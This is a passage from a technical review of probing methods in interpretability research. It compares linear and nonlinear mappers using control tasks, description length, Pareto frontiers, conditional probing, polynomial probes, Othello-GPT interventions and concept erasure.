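Mehrafarin and Konstas trained only linear mappers, but the same design could test the disputed gain on parts of speech. This would mean shuffling the real tags among all occurrences of each word, separately in the training and test sentences. "Love" would still be tagged as a noun as often as before, but the context would no longer show when. A linear mapper and an MLP trained on these tags could predict them only from the word itself. If the MLP's gain were as large on the shuffled tags as on the real ones, predicting tags better from individual words would be enough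 to explain it. If the gain disappeared, it must come from context, though it would still be unclear whether the network or the MLP derived the grammar from that context.

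## How much data and complexity does the gain cost?

Control tasks measure how much a mapper can memorise. Another approach is to measure how much each mapper has to learn before it predicts the concept well. If a nonlinear mapper gains two points after training on a few hundred labels, the activations probably hold the concept in a form that is easy to use. If it needs a million labels for the same gain, the mapper has probably learned more of the concept itself. Researchers have measured this amount in bits, training labels, memorisation capacity and parameters.

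### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, treat training a mapper as a communication problem. Alice has the activations and labels of n examples, and she wants to send the labels in as few bits as possible to Bob, who has only the activations.

If Alice and Bob already had the same trained mapper, Alice could give likely labels short codes. The code for a label with probability p would be −log2 p bits long, so the length of the whole message would be n times the mapper's cross-entropy on those labels. But Bob can't have the trained mapper, because training it requires the labels he is waiting for. If Alice ignored this, she could train a huge MLP to memorise every label, and her message would seem to need no bits.

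The online code gets the mapper to Bob without sending its weights:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a kind of mapper, its random starting values and a training procedure.
2. Alice sends the first t1 labels with a code that treats all K possible labels as equally likely. This costs t1 log2 K bits.
3. Both train the mapper on those labels. They follow the same procedure, so they end up with identical mappers.
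4. Alice uses this mapper's probabilities to send the next block, up to label t2.
5. Both retrain on all t2 labels, and they continue in this way until Bob has all n.

With S blocks, the total is

L = t1 log2 K − Σ log2 p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_(i+1), given their activations), summed over i = 1 to S − 1

where p_i is the mapper trained on the first t_i labels. Nothing in the formula counts parameters. A mapper pays for its complexity by predicting badly while it is still learning. It always predicts labels that it has not yet trained on, so memorising the labels of individual examples doesn't help.

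### Two mappers with nearly equal accuracy

Suppose Alice has 1,600 images, each labeled as striped or not, and sends the labels in five blocks. The invented figures below show the average code length per label for a linear mapper and an MLP.

| Labels Bob already has | Labels in the block | Linear, bits per label | MLP, bits per label | Linear, total bits | MLP, total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
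| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 50 | 90 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 70 | 120 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 100 | 140 |
| 800 | 800 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 160 | 144 |
| **All blocks** | **1,600** | | | **480** | **594** |

After training on all 1,600 images, the linear mapper has a held-out accuracy of 96% and the MLP 96.5%. However, the MLP's code is 114 bits longer because it learned more slowly.

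Voita and Titov split such a total into the bits needed to send the labels with a fully trained mapper and the bits needed to learn that mapper. If the fully trained linear mapper averages 0.19 bits per label on these images and the MLP averages 0.15, the first part is 304 bits for the linear mapper and 240 for the MLP. The second part is the remaining 176 bits for the linear mapper and 354 for the MLP. The MLP's better predictions save 64 bits, but learning it takes 178 more bits than learning the linear mapper.

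The classical rule, as *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) states it, is to prefer the class of models that gives the shorter code, which here is the linear mapper. *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (2023) instead combines several mappers in one code and lets the preferred one change as labels arrive. In the example, Alice could use the linear mapper for the first 800 labels and the MLP for the rest. This would take 464 bits plus a few for the switch, which is less than either mapper takes alone. The number of labels at which the MLP becomes the preferred mapper shows how much data the gain requires.

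### Results on real and random labels

Voita and Titov used Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech data and control task, with 950,028 training labels. A code that treats all 45 tags as equally likely would take more than 5,000 kilobits. They obtained these results on ELMo with an MLP that has two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

| Activations | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Online code, real | Online code, control |
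|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First trained layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Second trained layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

On the word vectors, the MLP predicts random tags more accurately than real ones, but the code for the random tags is 75% longer. The MLP can learn both, but it needs far fewer examples to learn the real tags.

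They also tried a variational code, in which Alice does send the mapper. Each weight has a probability distribution instead of an exact value, and the code is cheaper when the weights can stay imprecise. Its length is

KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ log2 p(label | activations)]

where α is the distribution that Alice and Bob assumed for the weights beforehand and β is the one after training. The first term is the cost of the mapper and the second is the cost of the labels. Voita and Titov chose an α that removes units the mapper doesn't need. On the first trained layer, the MLP started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. It kept 55 and 35 of them for real tags, and 272 and 260 for random ones.

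*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) objects that such results depend on α, since a researcher can choose an α that makes a favoured mapper look simple. The online code has no α, but it depends on the training procedure. On the part-of-speech data above, the two codes ranked the layers in the same order. On two of Voita and Titov's separate set of seven tasks, named entities and semantic relations, the variational code was shorter for the first trained layer than for the second, while the online code was shorter for the second.

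Voita and Titov did not test a linear mapper, but their appendix compares MLPs with one and two hidden layers on the same activations. On the second trained layer, with 1,000 units per hidden layer, the extra hidden layer raised accuracy from 97.0% to 97.3% but lengthened the online code from 107 to 115 kilobits. This is the kind of small accuracy gain in dispute, and the larger MLP was worse overall when measured by code length. Some of the gain may be chance, because the larger MLP's accuracy on that layer was 97.31% with one random seed and 97.48% with another.

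The appendix also shows that description length, which penalises slow learning, can reward capacity to memorise. On the first trained layer, the code for the control task was 477 kilobits with one hidden layer of 1,000 units and 790 kilobits with 50 units. The larger MLP had the shorter code because it learned the random tags faster, and each tag it learned helped whenever the word came up again. If an MLP gains two points by quickly memorising a list of words, its code may well be shorter than the linear mapper's. A shorter code for the MLP is therefore not evidence that the network represents grammar, unless a control has ruled out this kind of memorisation.

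### The answer can change with the amount of data

In the striped-image example, the MLP's code is 114 bits longer than the linear mapper's at 1,600 labels. Suppose each additional label takes 0.19 bits with the linear mapper and 0.15 with the MLP. The MLP then saves 0.04 bits per label and makes up the difference after another 2,850 labels, so its code would be shorter with more than 4,450 labels in total.

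Whitney, Song and colleagues show in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) that this problem is general. They plot a mapper's held-out cross-entropy against the number of training labels. A normal evaluation measures the height of this curve at one number of labels, and description length is the area under the curve up to that number. Mutual information corresponds to the height with unlimited data, if the mapper is flexible enough. When two curves cross, their ranking can depend on how many labels the researcher collected.

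Their theoretical example represents a string of d bits in two ways. The label is 1 if a secret subset of those bits has an odd sum, and 0 otherwise. One representation is the label itself, flipped at random in, for example, 2% of cases. A mapper that copies it is 98% accurate from the start and never improves. The other is the raw string, which is almost useless with few examples. But d linearly independent examples are enough to identify the subset exactly and reach 100% accuracy. That is two points better than copying the noisy label, even though none of the work of computing the label has been done in advance in the raw string.

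The same thing happened with ELMo's parts of speech. With 461 labels, the word vectors had the shortest description length, 12% below the first trained layer's, but with 474,838 labels, the first trained layer's was 43% below the word vectors'.

Whitney and colleagues therefore fix a target cross-entropy, ε, and measure what it takes to reach it. Their ε sample complexity is the smallest number of labels with which the mapper's expected cross-entropy is at most ε. Their surplus description length adds up the excess over ε along the way:

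Σ max(0, cross-entropy after i labels − ε), for i = 1, 2, 3, …

If the mapper never reaches ε with the available labels, both measures give only a lower bound, so a researcher can tell it is too early to judge. ELMo's first trained layer needed about 238,000 labels to reach ε = 0.1, and the second needed about 475,000. The word vectors had not reached it by then.

For two mappers on the same activations, though, which one needs fewer labels can depend on the target loss. In the striped-image example, the linear mapper reaches 0.35 bits with 200 labels, while the MLP needs 400. But the MLP reaches 0.18 bits with 800 labels, and the linear mapper is still at 0.19 after 1,600. Whitney and colleagues make the choice of target explicit, which is an improvement, but someone still has to choose it. It seems better to plot each mapper's loss against the number of labels and report where the curves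 cross.

### Accuracy against complexity

*Pareto Probing* observes that neither accuracy nor simplicity works as the only criterion for choosing a mapper. Picking the most accurate mapper is ordinary engineering and reveals little about the activations. Relying on simplicity alone favours one-hot word codes over BERT, because a very simple mapper can use little besides word identity.

Pimentel and colleagues instead plot the accuracy of many mappers against their complexity. A mapper is Pareto optimal if no other mapper is both simpler and more accurate, and the Pareto optimal mappers form a frontier. To summarise the frontier in one number, they calculate the area under it over a fixed range of complexity and call this area the Pareto hypervolume. They advise against reporting that number without the plot.

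For linear mappers, they measured complexity by the rank of the weight matrix or by its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Neither measure can compare a linear mapper with an MLP, so they also used one that works for both. They gave every occurrence of a word a shuffled label and measured how many of these labels the mapper could learn on its training set. Unlike a control task, this measures how well the mapper memorises individual examples.

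Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 mappers for each combination of language, task and representation, with between zero and five hidden layers. Simple mappers did about as well as complex ones on parts of speech and on labelling the grammatical relation between two words. A dictionary look-up based on the training labels got 86% of English parts of speech right. The researchers conclude that these tasks are too easy to reveal much.

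They then tried dependency parsing, in which the mapper has to recover the grammatical tree of a whole sentence. Here, accuracy did rise with complexity, and the representations' results differed clearly. The hypervolume in English was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText word vectors, but in Marathi it was 0.25 for BERT and 0.27 for fastText.

A Pareto graph is useful for checking whether a gain in accuracy needed the extra complexity. If the MLP is more accurate but also memorises more, neither mapper is better on both measures, and the graph only shows how much extra memorisation came with the gain. The graph is more informative if an MLP, perhaps one with very few hidden units, scores higher than the linear mapper without memorising more. Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech results include no such MLP, if control accuracy is the measure of complexity. Their ordinary linear mapper was as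 accurate as the MLP with 10 hidden units and memorised less.

### Conditional probing

The measures so far compare whole scores. Hewitt and colleagues wanted to know what the activations add to something simpler, such as the word's own vector. Scoring a mapper on each and subtracting can miss this. Suppose the activations encode the part of speech only for ambiguous words. A mapper would score worse on them than on the word vectors, because most words aren't ambiguous, and subtracting would make it look as if the activations add nothing.

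Conditional probing gives the baseline B to both mappers:

performance on [B, R] − performance on [B, 0]

Here [B, R] is the baseline B joined to the activations R, and 0 is a vector of zeros that replaces R. The activations now need to supply only what B lacks. If performance is measured as negative cross-entropy, the result estimates H_V(T|B) − H_V(T|B, R), which is the usable information about the concept T that R adds to B for the family V.

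The paper's main result is that part-of-speech information missing from the word vectors remains available deeper in a network than plain subtraction suggests. With plain subtraction, ELMo's first trained layer had 0.20 bits more than the word vectors on fine-grained tags, and the second layer had 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.21 and 0.20, so most of the apparent loss in the second layer was information that the word vectors already supplied. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer language model, part-of-speech information seemed to decay in the later layers, but the part that the word vectors lacked persisted much deeper. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning did not change the pattern.

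Hewitt and colleagues used linear mappers throughout, so these results compare layers and don't explain why one mapper is more accurate than another. But one can run the method once with linear mappers and once with MLPs. Suppose the linear mapper has a cross-entropy of 0.40 bits with the word vector alone and 0.20 with the activations added, while the MLP has 0.34 and 0.14. Adding the activations lowers cross-entropy by 0.20 bits for either mapper, and the MLP is better by 0.06 bits with or without them. The simplest explanation is that the MLP makes better use of the word vector. If instead both mappers had 0.40 bits with the word vector alone, the MLP's advantage would depend on something in the activations that the word vector lacks.

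Even then, it would be unclear whether the network or the MLP had worked out the grammar from the context. Conditional probing also doesn't measure how many labels the mapper needed. Hewitt and colleagues note that one could combine it with description length, which would address this gap.

### Nonlinear mappers that can do only a little more

An MLP's gain is hard to interpret partly because a wide MLP can compute many different functions. *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* (2026) compares a linear mapper with 513 parameters to an MLP with about 32,900, and treats the gap in their performance as a measure of how nonlinearly the audio model encodes a property. But the MLP has 64 times as many parameters, so it may also have learned a good deal itself. If a mapper added only one known operation to a linear one, its gain would have fewer possible explanations.

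Lee and Kondor give a mathematical argument for polynomials. They require a family of scoring functions to be unaffected by affine changes of coordinates, as MLPs are, and to form a finite-dimensional linear space, meaning that every score is a weighted sum of a fixed, finite list of functions. They prove that the only families of continuous functions that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some degree and the trivial family whose score is always zero. Linear mappers are the degree-1 case.

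One direction is easy, because replacing each variable in a quadratic by a weighted sum of variables plus a constant gives another polynomial of degree at most 2. Examples with one variable show why other functions fail. Shifting e^x only multiplies it by a constant, but rescaling x produces e^(2x), e^(3x) and so on, and no finite list of functions can generate all of these. ReLU fails in the same way, because ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1), ReLU(x − 2) and so on are linearly independent.

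The theorem is a weaker argument against MLPs than it may seem. It excludes them because the sum of two MLPs may need twice as many hidden units, so they don't form a linear space. But the mappers that do best in Lee and Kondor's experiments don't form one either. These are rank-1 quadratic mappers, which add a single product to a linear score:

(u·x + b)(v·x + c) + w·x + d

The sum of two such mappers generally contains two products. The better reasons to use these mappers are that they are small and that they stay rank-1 when the coordinates change.

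In the main experiment, the task was to say whether a subject and a verb agree in number. Lee and Kondor trained 30 linear mappers for grammatical properties on the activations of three Pythia language models. They applied these to the subject and to the verb, and gave the resulting 60 scores to a second mapper. The AUROC on test pairs was:

| Model | Linear | Rank-1 quadratic | Full quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
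| Pythia-70m | 0.733 | 0.901 | 0.819 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.740 | 0.930 | 0.855 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.755 | 0.955 | 0.872 |

The rank-1 mapper gained 16.8 to 20.0 points over the linear one. On these 60 scores, it has 184 parameters by the paper's formula, compared with 61 for the linear mapper. The full quadratic has 1,830 features and overfitted, with an AUROC of at least 0.995 on its 4,000 training pairs.

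### Why a cheap gain is stronger evidence

An MLP with 1,000 hidden units would have 62,001 parameters on the same 60 scores. If it gained 20 points, it could have learned a long list of special cases or carried out a complicated calculation. The rank-1 mapper has only 123 extra parameters, which leaves little room for either. It can add only one product of two weighted sums, so we know the linear mapper was missing a step of that kind. The rank-1 mapper's training and test AUROC differ by at most 0.029, which is further evidence against memorising.

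A second experiment supports this with even fewer parameters. The concept was a mismatch between a request and its response, where the model either answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. The mappers received two scores, one for the risk of the request and one for refusal. A linear mapper had an AUROC of 0.906 and a full quadratic 0.974. With two inputs, the linear mapper has three coefficients and the quadratic has six, and three extra coefficients are too few to memorize a list of examples.

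But a gain that takes little data and added complexity doesn't show that the network computed the concept. In the agreement experiment, Lee and Kondor took the subject and the verb from different sentences so that mappers couldn't recognise the sentence. The network therefore never processed the two words together and can't have computed whether they agree. It supplied the grammatical number of each word, and the mapper compared them. The gain of 20 points is strong evidence that the scores contain both grammatical numbers in a form that one multiplication can combine, but it isn't evidence that the network represents agreement between those words.

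The number of extra parameters also depends on the input. On 4,096 raw activations, a rank-1 mapper has 8,195 more parameters than a linear one, which is no longer a small addition. Mappers with equal numbers of parameters can still differ in capacity. Hewitt and Liang's small MLP memorised far more than a linear mapper of almost the same size. In *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) made a mapper for sentence structure nonlinear without adding any parameters, by replacing its measure of distance between words with one based on a radial basis function kernel. With regularisation, the mapper improved significantly in all six languages they tested. They infer that the network encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge nonlinearly. This is better evidence than a gain from a large MLP, but the kernel may still have made the mapper more capable, even without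 extra parameters.

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, use polynomials to detect harmful requests to language models. They train a linear mapper, freeze it, and then add terms one degree at a time, starting with degree 2. Each new degree only adds a correction to the existing score, so a researcher can measure its contribution. On some models, the polynomials improved accuracy for particular categories of harm by up to 10% over linear mappers and up to 6% over MLPs of the same size. These are the best cases among four models and many categories, so the typical gain is smaller.

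### Where polynomial mappers did not help

Polynomial mappers have also failed to improve on linear ones. Lee and Kondor trained a linear mapper with 513 parameters and a full quadratic mapper with 131,841 to predict whether a word is singular or plural from Pythia-70m's activations. Balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, was 0.919 for the linear mapper and 0.917 for the quadratic. The linear mapper took 38 seconds to train, and the quadratic took 44 minutes. For this concept, the linear mapper seems to capture all the information that a quadratic could use.

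Raising the degree above 2 also added almost nothing. For concepts that combine three properties, such as a singular noun that is the subject of its sentence, a degree-2 mapper gained 0.2 to 2.0 AUROC points over a linear mapper of the scores, and degree 3 added at most another 0.1.

On the agreement task, most of the benefit disappeared when the mappers used raw activations instead of the 60 scores. Multiplying the raw activations of subject and verb gained only 2.6 to 8.7 points over a linear mapper. On a harder version of the task, which also involved the verb's tense, the change ranged from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 2.5. The product helped mainly because 30 mappers had already learned from labelled examples which directions to multiply.

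The result closest to the disputed two points comes from five combined grammatical properties on Pythia-70m, where Lee and Kondor reduced the activations to 29 dimensions. On average, the linear mapper had an AUROC of 0.969 and the rank-1 mapper 0.985, a gain of 1.6 points for 61 extra parameters. An MLP with a matched number of parameters averaged only 0.848, with a standard deviation of 0.252, so some of its training runs probably failed. The rank-1 mappers benefited from at least 30 random restarts, from which Lee and Kondor kept the best on validation data.

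## What evidence beyond accuracy shows that a nonlinear gain is real?

In Lee and Kondor's agreement experiment, a mapper with only 123 extra parameters gained up to 20 points on a property that the network could not have computed. So even a gain that takes few extra parameters doesn't show how much of the concept comes from the network. To find that out, researchers have to experiment on the network as well as on the mapper. One of the best-known experiments of this kind used a small language model trained on the board game Othello.

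### Reading a board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps between two of the player's own. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes Othello-GPT, a model trained on 20 million random legal games to predict the next move. Its input was a list of the squares played, such as E3 or F4, without the rules or any description of the board.

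After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues also trained a version on data with no games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain its success.

They then trained mappers to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. A mapper that always answers "empty" is wrong 47% of the time. These are the error rates in per cent, for the trained network and for a copy with random weights:

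| Layer | Random, linear | Random, MLP | Gain | Trained, linear | Trained, MLP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 1.2 | 21.9 | 11.3 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 25.5 | 2.1 | 20.4 | 4.8 | 15.6 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 26.0 | 2.3 | 21.1 | 2.4 | 18.7 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 26.2 | 2.5 | 22.2 | 1.7 | 20.5 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 26.4 | 2.5 | 23.1 | 4.6 | 18.5 |

On the trained network, the MLP gains up to 20.5 points over the linear mapper. The same pattern appears in a second network, trained on a much smaller set of expert games, where the linear mapper is wrong on about 24% of squares and the MLP on 9% to 13%.

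Li and colleagues describe the MLP's gain on the random network as almost no improvement. That is fair compared with 20 points, but the gain is about as large as the disputed one on parts of speech. It also isn't due to chance, since no error rate had a standard deviation above 0.1 points across 100 runs with different random seeds. A gain of two points can therefore be highly repeatable even in an untrained network.

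Li and colleagues then tested whether the network uses the board state that the MLP decodes. They took an unfinished game, chose a square, and changed the activations in small steps until the MLP decoded a different disc there, keeping the MLP and the network's weights fixed. They edited layer 4 and every later layer, because editing only one layer leaves unedited information available to later computations. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed.

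In 1,000 test cases with boards that can occur in a real game, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases with altered boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is especially convincing because the edits there can't have worked by replacing one remembered game with another.

Li and colleagues' conclusion that the network represents the board has held up better than their conclusion that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

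### Whose disc, not which colour

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the network and changed the labels. Instead of black and white, they called each disc "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it was. On odd-numbered moves black was "mine", and on even-numbered moves white was. In the best layer for each mapper, the accuracies were:

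| Mapper | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| MLP | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

With the new labels, a linear mapper did better than the MLP had with the old ones. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly identical figures, rising from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last.

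We can explain the difference with a little algebra. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black when mt is 1 and white when mt is −1. This is the XOR relation again, so a linear mapper can't recover the colour from m and t. It can still recognise empty squares. If it did that perfectly and guessed every colour, it would be right on the 53% of squares that are empty and on half of the other 47%, or 76.5% in total. The linear mappers scored close to this, so they probably learned little about colour.

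The network had already tracked every flip and computed who owned each disc, so the MLP only had to combine ownership with whose turn it was. The 20-point gain was real in the sense that the activations determined the colours and a linear mapper couldn't recover them. But the gain arose because the labels used colour, while the network represented the board by ownership. It would be more accurate to say that the network stores ownership linearly than that it "stores colour nonlinearly".

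Other evidence supports the new labels. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads, the components that fetch information from earlier moves, that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. They also changed a disc's owner by adding one fixed vector to each layer. These edits left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for edits based on the MLP. For edits that removed discs, the averages were 0.02 and 0.11, respectively.

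Nanda and colleagues warn that researchers may be "projecting our preconceptions" when they choose labels. They imagine a network that predicts gravity, with a unit equal to the squared distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law. No procedure guarantees finding the best labels, but when an MLP beats a linear mapper, it is worth checking whether the gain disappears when the label is a simple combination of the concept and another known variable.

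### The random-weights baseline

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one shows whether the nonlinear gain depends on training. In layer 7 of Othello-GPT, the gain is 20.5 points with training and 2.5 without, so the MLP's capacity can't explain most of it. The part-of-speech gain on ELMo fails this test because it was largest on the untrained version.

The baseline is useful only if the mapper has learned what it can from the untrained network. Otherwise the baseline is too low, and any trained network will look good by comparison. Nanda and colleagues report accuracies of 34% to 37% for a linear mapper on a random network. Always answering "empty" would score about 53% on Li and colleagues' data, so something probably went wrong with that mapper's training.

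Even a good baseline cannot fully show that a gain is real, because a trained network may preserve its input better than a random one does. Suppose a network learned to keep an orderly record of all the moves but never computed the board state. An MLP might reconstruct some of the board from that record and fail on the scrambled activations of a random network. The gain would then depend on training, even though the trained network did not represent any discs.

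A network trained on the same inputs for a different task makes a better baseline. Jiang trained four-layer networks on sequences containing two types of bracket. Some learned to predict the type of the innermost open bracket, and others the nesting depth. Jiang then tried to read that bracket type from both groups. The test cases were balanced so that counting the brackets or looking at the last four symbols would give exactly 50% accuracy.

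| Trained to predict | Architecture | Layer | Linear | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket type | Transformer | Third | 0.961 | 0.969 |
| Bracket type | Mamba | Third | 0.804 | 0.852 |
| Depth (two classes) | Transformer | Third | 0.560 | 0.525 |
| Depth (two classes) | Transformer | Fourth | 0.572 | 0.517 |

Mamba updates a running state instead of using attention to look back at earlier symbols. The MLP's 4.8-point gain on Mamba is interesting because the MLP showed no gain on networks trained on depth. If the MLP could compute the bracket type itself from whatever a trained network preserves, it should have outperformed the linear mapper there too. The 0.8-point gain on the transformer is harder to interpret because the linear mapper's score had a standard deviation of 5.8 points across training runs.

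A linear mapper read the bracket type perfectly from the fourth layer of both architectures. Jiang suggests that early layers can hold partly nonlinear encodings that deeper layers make linear. On this view, the MLP gained on Mamba's third layer because it could do some of the computation that the fourth layer does. The network computes the concept, but it may not have finished at the layer where the gain appears.

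However, training on a different task doesn't always remove a concept. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared language models whose task required a property, such as the tense of a verb or the grammatical number of its subject, with models whose task did not. Mappers predicted the property about equally well from both, even when the models had learned their word vectors from scratch. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a network needs or uses a property, and neither does a gain in accuracy over any baseline.

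### Removing what a linear mapper can read

Another test removes everything that a linear mapper could use and trains an MLP on what remains. If the MLP still predicts the concept, it must be using information in a nonlinear form. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the removal step:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here h is the activation vector and μ is its average over all inputs. W rescales the activations to make them uncorrelated and equally variable, P picks out the directions that are correlated with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. For a concept that is either present or absent, there is at most one such direction. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that LEACE makes the smallest change, in average squared distance, of any affine method that achieves the goal.

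After the removal, inputs with the concept and inputs without it have the same average activations. Any weighted sum of activations then has the same average in both groups, so by the convexity argument used for XOR, no linear mapper does better than one that ignores its input.

LEACE changes nothing in the XOR example because the class averages are already equal. An MLP can still predict the concept afterward, so the test correctly detects the nonlinear information.

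Testing an MLP after LEACE can also miss nonlinear information. In the earlier example with activations a, u and v, the concept is the product auv, and u and v are equal 96% of the time. Only a is correlated with the concept, so LEACE removes a. But a is equally likely to be 1 or −1 whatever u and v are, so u and v alone can't predict the product. The MLP had used a nonlinear combination of all three activations, and without a its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

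A positive result also needs careful interpretation. Removing the directions correlated with parts of speech may leave plenty of information about which word is present, so the MLP may still succeed by memorising each word's tag.

The choice of metric also matters. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC when its average is the same with and without the concept. Suppose that after the removal, some weighted sum is 0 whenever the concept is absent. When the concept is present, the sum is 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the rest. Both averages are 0, but the sum ranks a positive example above a negative one 90% of the time. If the concept is present in half the inputs, a threshold of 0.5 classifies 95% of them correctly. A researcher should therefore use cross-entropy to compare the MLP with a new linear mapper on the same altered activations.

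Jiang shows that removing only the direction a trained mapper uses, a common shortcut, can leave the same information elsewhere in the activations. Suppose a network stores the same value y in two activations, h = (y, y), and the mapper reads the first. Removing the first disables that mapper, but a new one can read the second. In real networks, after Jiang deleted the mapper's direction, a new linear mapper on the same layer recovered the old accuracy, which was 1.000 before and after in one case and went from 0.987 to 0.988 in another.

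The shortcut had also led to wrong conclusions about whether networks use the information. On two tasks, tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones and combining permutations, deleting one direction removed at most 4.9% of the networks' accuracy above chance, so they seemed not to need the information the mapper extracted. Jiang then deleted directions one after another, training a new mapper each time, until linear mappers fell to chance or 100 directions had been deleted. This removed 78% to 98% of the networks' accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 3.9%. The networks did depend on the information, even though some linear mappers still scored above chance after 100 deletions.

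This kind of deletion is an incomplete test of a nonlinear gain because it targets only what linear mappers can read. In one of Jiang's Mamba networks, it reduced linear mappers to chance, but the network still solved the task. The network may have used the information in a form that those mappers missed, though a single training run is weak evidence. A complete test would also delete the nonlinear information, but nobody has a general method for doing that. Jiang cites an attempt that blocked one kind of nonlinear mapper but left the information readable by another.

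### Intervening on what the mapper found

The Othello edits test more directly whether the network uses the information, because they change the activations given to the MLP and then run the rest of the network on the edited activations. If the network's predicted moves then fit the new board, something that the edit changed must influence its predictions. Neither accuracy nor a random-weights baseline can show this.

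However, a successful edit doesn't show that the network uses the information in the same form as the mapper. Li and colleagues edited through a nonlinear mapper for colour, and Nanda and colleagues got equally good results by changing ownership linearly. The nonlinear edits probably worked because they changed ownership too. They could have changed whose turn it was instead, but then the network would have predicted the other player's legal moves, and the error counts would have been much higher.

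A network may also use a concept in some situations and a simpler method in others. From about halfway through a game, Othello-GPT often has the correct legal moves in a layer before the one where a linear mapper can read the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it has several circuits, some of which can work without the full board late in the game. Their edits still worked on late positions, reducing the average errors from 1.988 to 0.112, so the board can influence the moves even when the network may have another way of finding them.

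Failed edits are ambiguous as well. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, the predictions changed only when the edits covered enough layers. If they had edited only one layer and seen no effect, they might have concluded that the network doesn't use the board state. Successful edits can also mislead. Jiang cites work showing that an intervention can change the output through a normally dormant pathway.

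### Capacity in causal tests

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that an intervention using a flexible nonlinear function doesn't settle whether a gain comes from the mapper's extra capacity. Many researchers had hoped that interventions would settle this, since a mapper that has merely memorised labels shouldn't be able to control the network.

Some tests compare a network with an algorithm. In one task, a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and ends just after "Kristi gave it to", so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm records the order of the names in an intermediate variable. An invertible function, called an alignment map, converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which should hold this variable. The researcher replaces those coordinates with their values from another sentence, converts the result back into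 activations, and lets the network finish. The test succeeds if the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap is made to its variable.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, under a few assumptions, if the alignment map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. The most important assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that every output is reachable from each layer. The map can then act roughly as a look-up table, which identifies the exact inputs, looks up the output that the algorithm would give, and selects activations that make the network produce it. Mutual information failed to distinguish between networks for much the same reason.

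Their experiments show that real alignment maps can come close to this. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and trained nonlinear maps to make the swaps succeed. On models with random weights, which can't do the task at all, the swaps worked essentially 100% of the time. For the largest model, a nonlinear map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps followed the model's progress much more closely, but they sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also have learned part of the task.

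In a smaller network that judged whether two pairs of objects matched, linear maps worked much less well in the third layer than in the first, but with nonlinear maps the difference disappeared. Whether the third layer seems to hold the intermediate results in a usable form therefore depends on the map. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal tests need an assumption about how networks encode information, and that nobody has a principled way to choose how complex the map may be. The dispute over concept mappers is the same, except that it concerns accuracy rather than control over the network's output.

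*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that the theorem is less damaging than it looks. It accepts that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that such a map can find. But a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs, and an arbitrary look-up table won't. Sutter and colleagues' own results support this argument, because their nonlinear map failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. Generalisation is therefore a useful test, but not a conclusive one, since the maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names.

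The problem is less serious for the Othello edits. Li and colleagues trained their MLP only to predict the board, not to make the network output particular moves. They chose the starting layer that gave the best results, but that single setting can't encode the right moves for 2,000 altered boards. An intervention is therefore more convincing when researchers train the mapper only on concept labels and then test its effect on the network, preferably with words or objects the mapper has never seen.

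### Do networks store concepts nonlinearly?

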